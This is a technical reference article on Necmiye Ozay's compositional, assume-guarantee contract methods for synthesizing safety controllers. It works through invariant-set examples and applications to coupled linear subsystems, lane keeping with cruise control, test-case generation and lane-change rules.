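# Necmiye Ozay's compositional and contract-based synthesis of safety controllers

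## Why large safety problems are split, and what a contract between subsystems is

Necmiye Ozay is a control theorist and professor at the University of Michigan. She studies hybrid and cyber-physical systems, in which software that switches between discrete modes controls a continuous physical process, such as the motion of a car. *Necmiye Ozay receives IEEE CSS Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize* (University of Michigan, 2021) describes her as an early proponent of correct-by-construction control for such systems. A controller is correct by construction when its guarantee comes from how an algorithm computed it, not from later testing.

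Safety controller synthesis means computing, from a model of a system and a safety requirement, a controller that provably meets the requirement in that model. Because this works well only for small systems, Ozay and several co-authors split a large system into subsystems, each with its own controller. Each controller must keep its subsystem within a certain set of states, and its designer relies on the neighbouring subsystems staying within theirs.

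### Safety as staying in a set

A safety requirement is usually a set of acceptable states that the system must never leave. Staying in this set forever is harder than being in it now. One example is a system with a single state variable x that follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d(t), so x grows by a fifth at each step if nothing acts on it. The controller chooses an input u of size at most 1, without knowing the disturbance d, which has size at most 0.4.

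Suppose safety requires |x| ≤ 5. The state x = 4 meets this requirement, but no controller can guarantee that the system will stay safe from there. Even with the strongest braking input, u = −1, the worst disturbance moves the state to 4.2, then to 4.44, 4.73 and 5.07. From x = 3, the same input gives 3.6 − 1 + 0.4 = 3 at worst, so the controller can keep the state from rising above 3 indefinitely. The interval |x| ≤ 3 is a controlled invariant set, meaning a set of states in which some controller can keep the system forever. It is robust because the controller can do this against every allowed disturbance.

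The classical algorithm for computing such a set starts with all acceptable states, discards those from which no input guarantees an acceptable next state, and repeats the test, counting only the remaining states as acceptable. In the example, the bound on |x| shrinks from 5 to 4.67, 4.39 and 4.16, and approaches 3.

With more state variables, the sets take much more computation to represent. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Methods that describe sets by flat faces avoid the grid, but the number of faces can multiply from one pass to the next. Control theorists call this steep growth in computation the curse of dimensionality. In *Synthesis of separable controlled invariant sets for modular local control design*, Nilsson and Ozay (2015) gave it as their reason for seeking smaller subproblems. If six variables fall into three pairs,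 three grids of 10,000 points replace the single grid of a trillion.

The state of one subsystem usually affects the motion of another, an effect known as coupling. A controller designed for one subsystem in isolation is therefore not guaranteed to keep it safe once the others act on it.

### The assume-guarantee contract

An assume-guarantee contract deals with coupling by putting a limit on it. The contract for a subsystem is a promise about that subsystem's own behaviour, which holds provided that the others behave as assumed. In the safety problems treated here the promise is always of one kind: the state xᵢ of subsystem i will stay in a set Xᵢ, provided that each neighbour's state xⱼ stays in its own set Xⱼ. For systems that move in discrete time steps, Nilsson and Ozay wrote the condition that makes such promises keepable as

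∀ xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ ∃ uᵢ ∈ Uᵢ ∀ xⱼ ∈ Xⱼ ∀ dᵢ ∈ Dᵢ : xᵢ(t+1) ∈ Xᵢ,

where Uᵢ and Dᵢ contain the allowed inputs and disturbances. For every state in its own set, the local controller must have an input that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the neighbours do within theirs and whatever the disturbance. The order of the quantifiers matters. The input comes before the neighbours' states, so the controller has to choose it without knowing them. If it can measure a neighbour's state, the two quantifiers change places and the condition becomes easier to satisfy.

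When every subsystem satisfies the condition, the product of the local sets (all combinations of one state from each) is a controlled invariant set for the whole system. Nilsson and Ozay call this product a separable invariant set.

They also remarked on the "circular nature" of the problem: subsystem 1 meets its guarantee because subsystem 2 does, and vice versa. The reasoning is sound here, though many circular arguments are not, because each guarantee concerns the time step after the assumption it depends on. Suppose that all states lie in their sets at time 0. Every assumption then holds at time 0, so every controller can bring its own state into its set at time 1. Every assumption therefore holds at time 1, and the argument repeats for each later step. It requires both the one-step delay and the initial condition. If any state starts outside its set, the assumptions do not all hold at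 time 0 and the argument cannot start.

The circular dependence also makes the sets harder to find. The iterative algorithm described above computes a subsystem's set from how strongly its neighbours can affect it, but that depends on the neighbours' sets, which are also unknown. Nilsson and Ozay used matrix inequalities to solve for all the sets at once.

In continuous time there is no next step, and the circular argument can fail. Let dx/dt = √|y| and dy/dt = √|x|, with both variables starting at zero, and suppose each variable is guaranteed to stay at zero if the other does. Each guarantee holds under its assumption, because x does not move while y is zero, and y does not move while x is zero. Yet x = y = t²/4 also satisfies the equations, and in this solution both guarantees fail. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns of the same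 problem for equations that lack the usual smoothness condition, which √|x| violates at zero.

One remedy is to require the guarantee to hold for some short time δ longer than its assumption. The proof in *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) then uses induction over intervals of length δ, much as the discrete proof uses induction over steps. Weak satisfaction requires the guarantee to hold only for as long as the assumption does. According to *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024), this is enough for a cascade of subsystems, where influence runs in one direction only, but generally not for a feedback loop.

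### An example with two subsystems

A pair of coupled copies of the earlier system is small enough to solve by hand, and shows what a contract can cost. Let

x₁(t+1) = 1.2x₁(t) + b·x₂(t) + u₁(t) + d₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = 1.2x₂(t) + b·x₁(t) + u₂(t) + d₂(t),

with inputs of size at most 1 and disturbances of size at most 0.4. The positive number b measures the coupling. Each controller sees only its own state, and the contract for each subsystem is to stay within r of zero.

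Controller 1 knows x₁ but neither x₂ nor d₁. Under the contract, the unknown part of the motion, b·x₂ + d₁, can take any value up to br + 0.4 in either direction. To be sure that the next state is within r of zero, the controller must bring the known part, 1.2x₁ + u₁, within r − br − 0.4 of zero. Such a target exists only if this number is not negative, which gives the first condition:

(1 − b)r ≥ 0.4.

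The target is hardest to reach from the edge of the set. From x₁ = r the strongest inward input leaves the known part at 1.2r − 1, so the controller needs 1.2r − 1 ≤ r − br − 0.4. Rearranged, this is the second condition:

(0.2 + b)r ≤ 0.6.

States nearer to zero need less input, and the other edge is symmetric, so the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. By symmetry, they also apply to subsystem 2. The first condition sets a lower bound on r, because a small set leaves no room for the effects of what the controller cannot see. The second sets an upper bound, because in a large set the outward push exceeds the strength of the input.

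With weak coupling, b = 0.1, the conditions allow any r from about 0.44 to 2. The largest contract, r = 2, keeps the pair in a square of area 16. A joint controller, which is designed for the whole system and uses both states, can keep the pair in a larger hexagon where |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₁ + x₂| are all at most 3. The hexagon's area is 36 − 9 = 27.

To check this, we first allow for the disturbances, which can shift each state by up to 0.4 and the sum by up to 0.8. The joint controller must therefore bring each state within 2.6 of zero and the sum within 2.2. From the corner (3, 0), the system drifts to (3.6, 0.3), and the inputs −1 and −0.7 bring it to (2.6, −0.4), whose sum is 2.2. From the corner (3, −3), it drifts to (3.3, −3.3), and the inputs −1 and 1 bring it to (2.3, −2.3), whose sum is zero. The other four corners follow by symmetry. Every other state in the hexagon is a weighted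 average of the corners, and the same weighted average of the corner inputs keeps it inside the hexagon.

The hexagon does not contain the whole square, since the coordinates of the corner (2, 2) sum to 4. But the averaging argument also works for the two shapes together. The joint controller can therefore keep the state inside the octagon that encloses both, which has an area of 30. It secures every state that the contract secures, and nearly as many others.

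This loss is the first form of conservatism, which means giving up safe states or achievable tasks that some controller could have secured. Letting each controller see both states would not recover the loss as long as the set is a square, because the second condition would still apply at the corner (r, r) and r could not exceed 2. The loss comes from promising a separate interval for each state. Separate intervals must allow both states to be at their upper limits together, where the coupling pushes both outwards. The hexagon lets x₁ reach 3 by ruling out a large x₂ of the same sign, and no pair of separate promises can express that rule.

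With strong coupling, b = 0.6, the contract fails for every r, because the first condition requires r ≥ 1 and the second requires r ≤ 0.75. Using different bounds r₁ and r₂ for the two subsystems does not help, because adding the corresponding conditions gives r₁ + r₂ ≥ 2 and r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.5. A joint controller can still hold the square r = 0.75. The drift 1.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ is at most 1.35 in that square. Because the controller has access to both terms, it can cancel all but 0.35 of the drift, and the disturbance brings the total to at most 0.75.

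This second form of conservatism, failure where a solution exists, arises here because neither local controller can measure its neighbour's state. The first form has a different cause, which is absent here because the safe set is a square and separate intervals describe it exactly. For controller 1, the unmeasured terms alone could amount to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85, which is more than the whole set allows. If each controller could measure the other's state, the first condition would relax to r ≥ 0.4, and contracts with r between 0.4 and 0.75 would work.

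### Ozay's programme

Ozay used contracts for switching logic before she applied them to continuous motion. With Nuzzo, Xu and five others, she wrote *A Contract-Based Methodology for Aircraft Electric Power System Design* (2014), which considers a controller that opens and closes switches so that generators keep an aircraft's electrical buses (the distribution points that feed its equipment) powered after faults. The paper defines a contract more generally, as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G. When two components work together, each one's guarantee can ensure part of what the other assumes, so the combined system needs to assume less about its environment than the two contracts do separately.

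In one test, the controller was split into a part for alternating current (AC) and a part for direct current (DC). The split became feasible only after the AC part also guaranteed that both of its buses would always have power, which the DC part could then rely on. Synthesizing a single controller took 1.6 seconds and produced 32 states, while the two local controllers took about half a second each and had 4 and 8 states. The saving matters little in practice at this size. The case was also easy because power flows from the AC part to the DC part and the guarantees do not depend on each other in a circle.

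Nuzzo and colleagues named two sources of conservatism in such designs. The first is that local controllers have only local information, which is why the contract fails at b = 0.6. Only a change in the control architecture, such as a new sensor, can remove this limitation. The second is that an algorithm may fail to find suitable local controllers even when they exist.

In *Control for Composition*, a position paper on connected vehicles dated 16 December 2013, Ozay argued that vehicles were becoming too complex for the usual practice of designing control logic by hand and checking it afterwards. Exhaustive checking works only for simple systems, and random simulation can miss important bugs. She proposed automatic synthesis instead, with control acting as a "gluing mechanism". Supervisory controllers would shape the behaviour of subsystems so that engineers could combine them and the guarantees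 for the whole system would follow from those for its parts.

Ozay's position paper listed four advances that this would require. The first was a reusable form of interface specification that describes both physical and software modules. The second was scalable synthesis of decentralised controllers that need not act in lockstep. The other two were architectures that tolerate communication delays and vehicles moving in and out of range, and controllers that can handle both adversarial and cooperating agents. Contracts as defined above mainly address the first two.

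The US National Science Foundation funded a project on this approach from February 2016 to January 2021. In the project's abstract, *CAREER*, Ozay described the long-run goal as a "plug and play" framework, in which engineers could replace or upgrade one subsystem without losing the guarantees for the whole system. The contract in the example allows this for subsystem 1, because engineers can use any new controller that keeps |x₁| ≤ r without redesigning or re-examining controller 2.

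In the abstract, Ozay calls the promises between subsystems interface rules and describes them as pairs of assumptions and guarantees. She planned to develop algorithms that would compute these rules explicitly and then solve a local synthesis problem for each subsystem. She also planned to study what she called the modularity-performance trade-off by ordering the rules and tuning their complexity. In the example, the simplest rule is one interval per subsystem. A rule that also bounded x₁ + x₂ would secure more states, but the two controllers would then have to coordinate.

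On a poster for the same project, Ozay drew the trade-off as three nested regions. The largest contains everything that a centralised controller can achieve. The middle region contains what local controllers can achieve if the designer of each uses models of all the other subsystems and their controllers. Ozay described this design problem as undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance. The smallest region, which she labelled "modularly achievable (and tractable)", contains what local controllers can achieve if their designers know only a summary of the other subsystems' behaviour. A designer who uses contracts chooses to work within this region. The poster also reports synthesis methods that handle actuator delays, which multiply the number of states to consider, and missing measurements, which leave the controller with partial information. Another result lets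 groups of agents follow their paths without collision or deadlock.

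## Coupled linear subsystems: computing all the local safe sets together

The designer must first choose the set that each subsystem is guaranteed to stay in. The two-subsystem example had only one unknown, r, so a hand calculation was enough. But most subsystems have several state variables, and their sets can take many shapes. At the 2016 American Control Conference, Nilsson and Ozay presented a method for computing these sets for linear systems and using them to design each controller separately.

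### The model

The method applies to any number of subsystems of the form

xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢᵢxᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Bᵢuᵢ(t) + Eᵢdᵢ(t),

where xᵢ is now a list of several state variables and the sum runs over the other subsystems. The matrix Aᵢᵢ describes the subsystem's own motion and Aᵢⱼ the coupling from subsystem j. Inputs and disturbances act directly on their own subsystem only. Linear inequalities bound the inputs, the disturbances and the acceptable states, and the designer decides in advance how to divide the system.

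The problem is to find sets Xᵢ of acceptable states, one for each subsystem, that together satisfy the condition for a separable invariant set. As before, each state in Xᵢ needs a single input that keeps the subsystem in Xᵢ for all the neighbours' states and all disturbances.

### Searching for the sets

Nilsson and Ozay restricted the search to linear feedback, uᵢ = Kᵢxᵢ, in which each input is a fixed weighted sum of the subsystem's own state variables. If a controller can also measure its neighbours' states, the sum can include those variables.

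They also considered only symmetric polytopes, which are flat-faced sets that look the same when reflected through the origin:

Xᵢ = {xᵢ : every entry of ZᵢHᵢxᵢ is between −1 and 1}.

The designer chooses Zᵢ, and the algorithm looks for Hᵢ, an invertible matrix that stretches and shears the shape. Each row of Zᵢ produces a pair of parallel faces, so more rows allow a more complicated set. For a subsystem with two variables, two rows give a parallelogram and eight rows give a polygon with up to sixteen sides.

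Even with these restrictions, the problem is not convex, so the average of two solutions may not be a solution. The unknown shape appears both in the set where the state starts and in the faces the state must not cross, where it is multiplied by the unknown feedback. Solvers for non-convex problems can stop without finding a solution even when one exists.

Nilsson and Ozay therefore replaced the problem with a set of linear matrix inequalities. Each requires a symmetric matrix M, whose entries are linear expressions in the unknowns, to be positive definite, meaning that vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. For the matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, s), this means p > 0 and ps > q². The solutions of a linear matrix inequality form a convex set, which standard software can search efficiently.

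Matrices enter because a quadratic expression can prove that no state crosses a face. Suppose that y and d both lie between −1 and 1, and that we want to prove that 0.7y + 0.2d never exceeds 1. The difference between the two sides is

1 − 0.7y − 0.2d = 0.35(1 − y²) + 0.1(1 − d²) + [0.35(1 − y)² + 0.1(1 − d)² + 0.1].

The first two terms cannot be negative while y and d are within their bounds, and the bracket is positive for any y and d. In the actual problem, the multipliers, here 0.35 and 0.1, are unknowns, and the bracket is positive for any y and d exactly when a certain matrix is positive definite. The method needs one such proof for each pair of faces. This step, known as the S-procedure, excludes no solutions here.

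The next step loses some solutions. The matrices still contain products of unknowns, which Nilsson and Ozay removed by introducing auxiliary variables. To make the resulting inequalities linear, they dropped a positive term and fixed part of an auxiliary matrix that could have been arbitrary. Both changes make the inequalities harder to satisfy. Any solution still gives valid sets and feedback matrices, but a separable invariant set may exist even if the solver finds no solution.

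The solver can improve on its first solution. Nilsson and Ozay rewrote the inequalities around the previous solution so that the only term they discarded is quadratic in the change from that solution. When the steps are small, this term is very small, so discarding it has little effect even over repeated updates. The designer can also require a set to include specific states that a local task will need, but this adds inequalities and some conservatism.

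### Designing each controller separately

The feedback found in the search shows only that at least one controller can keep each promise, so the designer can discard it once the sets are known. The designer then needs the set of all inputs that keep the promise.

For a given state xᵢ, an allowed input uᵢ belongs to this set if it satisfies one inequality for each face. If h is the row of numbers that defines the face, so that h·xᵢ ≤ 1 inside the set, the inequality is

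h·Bᵢuᵢ ≤ 1 − h·Aᵢᵢxᵢ − (the neighbours' largest push) − (the disturbance's largest push),

where both pushes are measured in the direction of h. The neighbours' largest push is a constant that a small optimisation over their sets can supply in advance. While the system is running, the controller therefore needs only its own state to work out which inputs are safe. There is always at least one, since Kᵢxᵢ qualifies.

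In the two-subsystem example with b = 0.1 and r = 2, the safe inputs for controller 1 are those with |1.2x₁ + u₁| ≤ 1.4. At x₁ = 0, every input from −1 to 1 is safe. At x₁ = 1, the safe inputs range from −1 to 0.2, and at the edge of the set, x₁ = 2, only −1 is safe. The controller can therefore choose inputs that serve other goals when the state is near the middle of the set, but it has fewer choices as the state approaches the edge.

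Nilsson and Ozay stated the goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time, such as "always eventually return to region G". They proved that if each local controller achieves its own goal using only safe inputs, all the goals hold in the combined system. The designer must still show that each goal is achievable whatever the neighbours do within their sets, but each of these problems involves only one subsystem's state variables.

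### Three examples

The first test had three subsystems in a row, each with two state variables. Without control, a subsystem's state rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks to 0.8 of its length at each step, and each neighbour adds 0.1 times its state. Each input component can have a magnitude of at most 0.65 and each disturbance component at most 0.4, while every state variable must stay within 1 of zero. Nilsson and Ozay used eight pairs of faces per subsystem, with random initial directions, and found three invariant sets in 11 seconds.

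They reported that their implementation of an earlier method, which looks only for linearly transformed boxes, found nothing. They attributed this to the rotation and called the more flexible shapes crucial. Their explanation is plausible, because after a 45-degree rotation a square's corners stick out past where its sides were. Even after shrinking, the corners are 1.13 times as far from the centre as the original sides.

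But boxes do solve the problem. Suppose each subsystem guarantees that both of its variables stay within 0.55 of zero, and its controller cancels the subsystem's own motion completely. This takes an input of at most 0.62, which is within the limit. The two neighbours together then add at most 0.11 and the disturbance at most 0.4, so the next state is within 0.51 of zero. This controller is also linear and uses only local information. The earlier method therefore failed because of its search, not because of the shape of the sets.

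Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2019), in *Compositional Synthesis of Decentralized Robust Set-Invariance Controllers for Large-scale Linear Systems*, applied a different method to the same example. It solves a series of small linear programs and does not assume linear feedback. It took 0.25 seconds and gave smaller sets. The two times come from different studies four years apart, so their ratio is only a rough guide to relative speed. Ghasemi and colleagues wanted small sets to keep each subsystem close to its normal operating point, but a designer who wants to protect as many starting states as possible would prefer large ones.

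In the second test, springs and dampers connect five inverted pendulums. There are no outside disturbances, but the coupling is strong. If both neighbours of a pendulum could be anywhere in the acceptable range, they could change its velocity by up to 1.2 in one 0.1-second step, more than the velocity limit of 1. Nilsson and Ozay gave each controller the states of the adjacent pendulums as well as that of its own pendulum. With six pairs of faces per pendulum, the first solution and five rounds of improvement took 28 seconds in total. Each pendulum is still guaranteed to stay in its own set, but the guarantee now depends on working communication.

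The third test shows why such promises are useful. A tether connects a drone to a ground robot, for example to power the drone, and pulls on both vehicles. For simplicity, each vehicle moves along a line and has two state variables, position and velocity. The tether acts as a spring with coupling constant 0.1, and the inputs can be at most 0.3. Computing the two vehicles' safe sets took 1.7 seconds.

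Each vehicle then received a surveillance task. The robot had to keep returning to two target regions, positions between 0.2 and 0.35 and positions between -0.35 and -0.2. The drone had to do the same for positions between 0.05 and 0.18 and their mirror image. To design each controller, Nilsson and Ozay started from one target region and worked backwards, repeatedly adding the states from which a safe input could bring the vehicle into the set found so far, whatever the other vehicle did. Eventually this set included the opposite target. By symmetry the return trip was also possible, so the vehicle could travel back and forth forever.

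Next they moved one of the drone's targets further out, to between 0.18 and 0.33, and designed a new controller for the drone alone. The drone now pulled on the robot differently, but the robot's controller already allowed for any drone motion within the drone's set. In simulation, both vehicles completed their tasks without any change to the robot.

Nilsson and Ozay found that enlarging the sets made such tasks impossible for controllers of this kind, even though larger sets give each vehicle more room. Every state added to one vehicle's set is another state that its neighbour must be able to handle. If the drone may be up to 1 from the centre, the robot must reserve an input of 0.1 to counter its pull. If the drone may be up to 2 away, the robot must reserve 0.2, which leaves only 0.1 for everything else. The contract with the largest sets is therefore not necessarily the best one for a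 task.

### Where the method gives up solutions

Two of the losses come from the form of the contract, and both appeared in the two-subsystem example. Product-shaped sets leave out some safe states, and controllers without information about their neighbours can fail where a joint controller succeeds. A better algorithm cannot recover either loss, but communication can recover the second, as in the pendulum example.

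The restriction to linear feedback causes a different loss. Sadraddini and Belta (2017), in *Distributed Robust Set-Invariance for Interconnected Linear Systems*, describe linear laws as a much more limited class than piecewise affine ones, which apply different linear formulas in different regions. For example, piecewise affine feedback can hold the hexagon that the joint controller can hold at b = 0.1, but linear feedback cannot. To stay in the hexagon, the controller must apply u₁ = −1 at the corner (3, 0) and at most −0.7 at (0, 3). The corner (3, −3) is the difference between these two points, so linear feedback would have to apply at least −0.3 there, but staying in the hexagon requires at most −0.7.

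For the local intervals in that example, restricting control to linear feedback loses nothing, since u₁ = −x₁/2 is enough for r = 2. The difficulty arises when a subsystem has two or more variables, as most do. Discarding the linear feedback after computing the sets does not remove the difficulty, because the sets are still ones that linear feedback could keep invariant.

The relaxation to matrix inequalities can miss solutions, even ones with linear feedback and the chosen shapes. Nilsson and Ozay could measure the effect of discarding the positive term after finding a solution, but they considered the effect of fixing part of the auxiliary matrix harder to judge. The earlier box method relies on similar techniques and failed, which suggests that such losses can matter in practice.

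They acknowledged that choosing the sets before designing for the tasks is more conservative than considering all the interactions at once. The search does not account for the vehicles' tasks unless the designer specifies states that the sets must include.

### The search still involves the whole system

The sets must be computed together, although the controllers can be designed one at a time. The largest matrices in the method have 6n + 1 rows, where n is the number of state variables in the whole system, or 3n + 1 if there are no disturbances. Each pair of faces also has its own group of matrices. The three rotating subsystems together have only six variables and 24 pairs of faces, yet the auxiliary matrices contain more than 15,000 unknowns.

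If the number of faces per subsystem stays the same, the number of unknowns grows roughly with the cube of the number of subsystems. This is much slower than the growth of a grid, whose size multiplies with every added variable, but it still limits the method to systems of moderate size. The search also requires the models of all the subsystems, so Ghasemi and colleagues say that the method is not compositional, although the controllers it produces are decentralised.

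Nilsson and Ozay recognised the problem and were working on a version that would distribute the computation. The later *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) searches for contracts by solving a smaller convex program for each subsystem. *Provably Safe Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* also uses separable sets, which keep the computation per vehicle constant as the platoon grows but introduce some conservatism.

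### Checking a product set locally loses nothing

When we check subsystem 1, we allow its neighbours to be anywhere in their sets, including in combinations that seem unlikely. This adds no further conservatism for a product set, provided that the controllers are already fixed.

In discrete time, this is because the next state of the whole system lies in the product exactly when each subsystem's next state lies in its own set. The product includes every combination of local states, so checking the whole system means checking each subsystem against every combination of its neighbours' states, which is what the local check does.

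*Invariance is Compositional for Continuous-time Systems* (Cherkaoui Dekkaki, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in continuous time, a product set is robustly invariant for the whole system if and only if each local set is robustly invariant for its subsystem, with the neighbours ranging over their own sets. Earlier work on contracts had shown only that local invariance is sufficient. The theorem assumes the smoothness condition that the earlier example with √|x| violates.

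Local invariance is necessary for the product to be invariant. A point on the boundary of one subsystem's local set, combined with any states of the neighbours in their own local sets, gives a point on the boundary of the product. If the product is invariant, the velocity there cannot point out of it, so that subsystem's part of the velocity cannot point out of its local set. The converse requires directions that are safe for each local set to be safe for the product when combined. This is true for convex sets, and Cherkaoui Dekkaki and colleagues extended it to a wider class that includes some sets with awkward corners.

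Their example is a direct-current power grid with 100 generating units, each of which must keep its voltage between 47.2 and 48.6 volts. Checking the grid takes 200 inequalities, one for each end of each unit's range. At 47.2 volts, a unit's controller supplies at least 1 ampere more than the largest load can draw, and none of its neighbours can have a lower voltage, so current from them can only raise the unit's voltage. The same reasoning applies in reverse at 48.6 volts. The grid is an easy case because, at the edge of the range, the coupling never pushes a voltage out of range. Adding a unit with the same range takes only two more inequalities.

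The theorem is for verifying units whose controllers are already fixed. Cherkaoui Dekkaki and colleagues left designing controllers and sets together to future work. This limit is also why the result does not contradict the failure at b = 0.6. The joint controller there keeps the pair in a square, which is a product set, and with that controller fixed, checking each subsystem separately confirms this. The contract failed because neither controller had access to the other subsystem's state.

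## Vehicles: lane keeping with cruise control, highway driving and platoons

In the linear examples, each subsystem affected its neighbours in proportion to its own state. Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, two functions of the same car, affect each other in a more complicated way. Lane keeping steers the car to stay in its lane. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has chosen, or slows down to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016), Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, including Ozay, synthesized controllers for cruise control alone. But drivers can use both functions at once, and each then changes the conditions under which the other works.

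### Steering and speed in one car

Speed affects lane keeping in several ways. A car that points slightly away from the direction of the lane drifts sideways at a rate proportional to its speed. A heading error of one degree causes a drift of 0.26 m/s at 15 m/s and 0.52 m/s at 30 m/s. At higher speeds the tyres also damp sideways motion less, and the same bend requires the car to turn faster. Steering affects speed through a single term, νr, where ν is the car's sideways velocity and r is its yaw rate, the rate at which it turns.

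Smith, Nilsson and Ozay (2016) applied contracts to vehicle safety systems in *Interdependence quantification for compositional control synthesis*. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) describes a contract that limits the variables coupling lane keeping and cruise control. The model is linear, with coefficients that vary with a quantity such as speed. An iterative algorithm computes a controlled invariant set for each function that meets the contract, and the two controllers together keep the car safe.

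Xu and colleagues wrote their own contract for the same pair of functions. The lane-keeping controller assumes that the car's speed v stays between a lower and an upper bound. It guarantees that the car's sideways position, sideways velocity ν, heading error and yaw rate r stay within fixed limits on any road whose bends are not too sharp. The cruise controller assumes that |νr| never exceeds νₘrₘ, the product of the limits on ν and r. It guarantees that v stays within its bounds as long as the car ahead accelerates and brakes within set limits. It must also stay at least τv + D₀ behind that car, where τ is a time gap and D₀ is the distance required at standstill.

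The designer chooses these bounds before computing any sets. Suppose the limits are 1 m/s for sideways velocity and 0.3 radians per second for yaw rate. Steering can then change the car's forward speed at a rate of at most 0.3 m/s². For comfort, cruise control usually brakes at no more than 0.2 to 0.3 g, so it must reserve 10 to 15% of its braking to offset steering. A wider speed range makes the cruise controller's guarantee easier to meet, but the lane-keeping controller must then handle both slow response at low speeds and fast drift at high speeds.

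The bound νₘrₘ is also conservative, because it allows both variables to reach their limits at once. If lane keeping confined them to an ellipse with axes along ν and r that just fits within the limits, their product could reach only half of νₘrₘ. The cruise controller would then reserve twice the braking it needs for this purpose. Bounding the variables by separate intervals caused the same loss in the two-subsystem example.

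The lower speed bound has to be positive because the steering model divides by speed. But if the car ahead stopped, no controller could keep the car moving and also maintain its distance. The contract therefore suits flowing traffic, and a car that may have to stop needs another arrangement at low speeds.

Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2024), in *Contract composition for dynamical control systems*, object more generally to contracts that put guarantees on a subsystem's internal state, which they say should not be part of its interface. The lane-keeping guarantee, for example, covers four variables, although the cruise controller needs only a bound on νr. A supplier who had to promise only that bound could redesign the lane-keeping function more freely. Sharf and colleagues instead define contracts on inputs and outputs, and use linear programs to check whether the components' contracts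 imply one for the whole system. The computation required grows linearly with the number of components. Their algorithms do not compute controllers.

### Control barrier functions

To keep these promises, Xu and colleagues used control barrier functions. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the set to be kept invariant contains the states where h is at least zero. At every state in this set, some allowed input must satisfy

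dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a fixed positive number. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. It can never drop below h(0)e^(−γt), so a state that starts in the set stays there.

In the car model, dh/dt depends linearly on the input, so an input is safe at a given state if it satisfies one linear inequality. Nilsson and Ozay's polytopes gave one such inequality for each face. An ordinary controller, which may be a black box, computes a steering angle or a wheel force, and the safety controller applies the nearest input that satisfies the inequality. An explicit formula gives this input, so it is easy to compute in a car.

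Finding h is harder. For lane keeping, Xu and colleagues looked for a polynomial that meets the condition at every speed within the contract and for every permitted bend. They proved the condition by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which extends the identity used for linear subsystems in the previous section. As in that section, the unknown safe set multiplies the unknown control law, so they alternated between the two, fixing one while improving the other. The set never shrinks between rounds, but it may stop growing before it is as large as possible. They then discarded the control law and kept only h, much as Nilsson and Ozay discarded their linear feedback.

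For cruise control, they derived the barrier function from the physics of braking and an optimisation. They tested the combination in CarSim, an industry-standard vehicle simulator. Their guarantee requires the control laws to be smooth enough, which rules out the failure of circular reasoning seen in the √|x| example.

### Using safe sets to find hard tests

A synthesized safe set can also help engineers test a controller they already have. Many simulated crashes reveal little about a controller because no controller could have prevented them, such as when a very slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin, Yang, Nilsson, Ozay and colleagues, 2018) looks for situations in which staying safe is difficult but possible, and finds them on the boundary of a controlled invariant set.

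The single-variable example at the start of this reference shows why. A failure from x = 4 can't be used to judge a controller, because every controller can fail from there. But if a controller applies −0.9 instead of the full −1 at the boundary, x = 3, the worst disturbance moves the state to 3.1, from which no controller can guarantee safety.

A good test also needs a well-chosen disturbance, such as a lead car that brakes at the wrong moment. Chou and colleagues found such disturbances by solving the safety problem with the roles of controller and disturbance reversed. Their algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find the states from which some disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does, and records that disturbance. Where no disturbance can force a violation, they used a simple rule that pushes the state outwards as far as possible at each step.

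They applied the method to cruise control and lane keeping and found failures in several standard types of controller, including model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan. They also found failures in Comma AI's open-source driving software. The safe set can serve as a supervisor that overrides the controller only when the controller's chosen input could take the state out of the set.

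If the set is so conservative that it leaves out many states a controller could have kept safe, the states on its boundary are easier to handle and the tests are less useful. Chou and colleagues therefore stated their hypothesis for sets that are "large enough". They also treated the two functions separately, and their model of speed leaves out the effect of steering. Their sets therefore show that a safe response exists for each function alone, but do not show that one exists for both together.

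### Lane changes and responsibility

Cars on a motorway also affect each other through sudden events. When a car changes lane, the car behind it in the new lane has a different car ahead, at a different distance. Rutledge, Chou and Ozay (2021), in *Compositional Safety Rules for Inter-Triggering Hybrid Automata*, call such a decision a triggering action because it resets the state of another agent. They allow triggering actions but require the agents' motions to be otherwise independent, whereas the contract methods described so far allow continuous coupling but no triggering actions.

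The model of each car has three state variables: its own speed, the gap to the car ahead, and the speed of the car ahead. The acceleration of the car ahead is a disturbance. Each car has a robust controlled invariant set for driving within its lane, which the designer can compute without considering the rest of the traffic. Because the sets have no circular dependencies, adding cars does not make them harder to compute.

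Two rules then keep all the cars safe. The self-safety rule requires each car to choose an acceleration that keeps its state in its own set if no reset occurs. The responsibility rule lets a car change lane only if every car whose state the change might reset, including the one changing lane, ends up in its own set. For the other cars, this must hold whatever acceleration they choose at that moment.

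Rutledge and colleagues proved that if all the cars start in their sets and follow both rules, every car stays in its set forever. At each step, either a car's state evolves normally and the car's self-safety keeps it in its set, or one or more cars reset the state after checking that the new one will be in the set. Controllers that follow the rules always exist, because a car can stay in its lane. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover emergencies in which the only safe response is to swerve.

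Here the car that acts must protect the others, whereas in the earlier contracts each subsystem had to tolerate anything its neighbours might do within their sets. The acting car's controller therefore needs to know the other cars' states and safe sets, while a controller for a coupled linear subsystem could often work with its own state alone.

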